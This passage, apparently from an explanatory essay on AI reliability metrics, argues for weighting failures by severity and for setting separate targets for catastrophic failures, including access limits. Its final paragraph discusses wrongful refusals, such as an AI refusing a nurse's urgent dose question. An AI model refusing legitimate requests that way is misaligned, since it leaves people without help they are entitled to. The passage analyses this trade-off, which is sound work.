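| Serious | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Catastrophic | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

This model has 3.7 nines over all failures. Eliminating every minor failure would raise that to 5.0 nines but reduce expected harm by less than 2%. Pan and colleagues expect severity to be heavy-tailed for AI agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic, so an unweighted count could be just as misleading in practice.

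The rarest failures dominate the weighted total and are the hardest to measure. Even three million clean responses would not rule out a rate of one catastrophic failure per million. At that rate, the expected harm from catastrophes would be 1,000,000 instead of 10,000. The total would then depend almost entirely on a failure rate that the test couldn't determine, multiplied by a harm score that people may never agree on.

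Setting a separate target for each level of severity, rather than adding all failures together, prevents a large drop in minor failures from offsetting a small increase in catastrophic ones. A developer might allow 100 minor failures and one serious failure per million responses. For catastrophic failures, it might require evidence beyond testing, such as strict limits on what the model can access.

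Wrongful refusals also vary in severity. Someone who wants a joke can rephrase the request, while a nurse who asks about a dose in an emergency may not have time. A developer might accept 12,500 refused jokes to prevent one answer that helps someone build a weapon, but not 12,500 refused emergency questions to prevent one insult. The threshold should therefore depend on both the harm a safeguard prevents and the requests it is likely to refuse.
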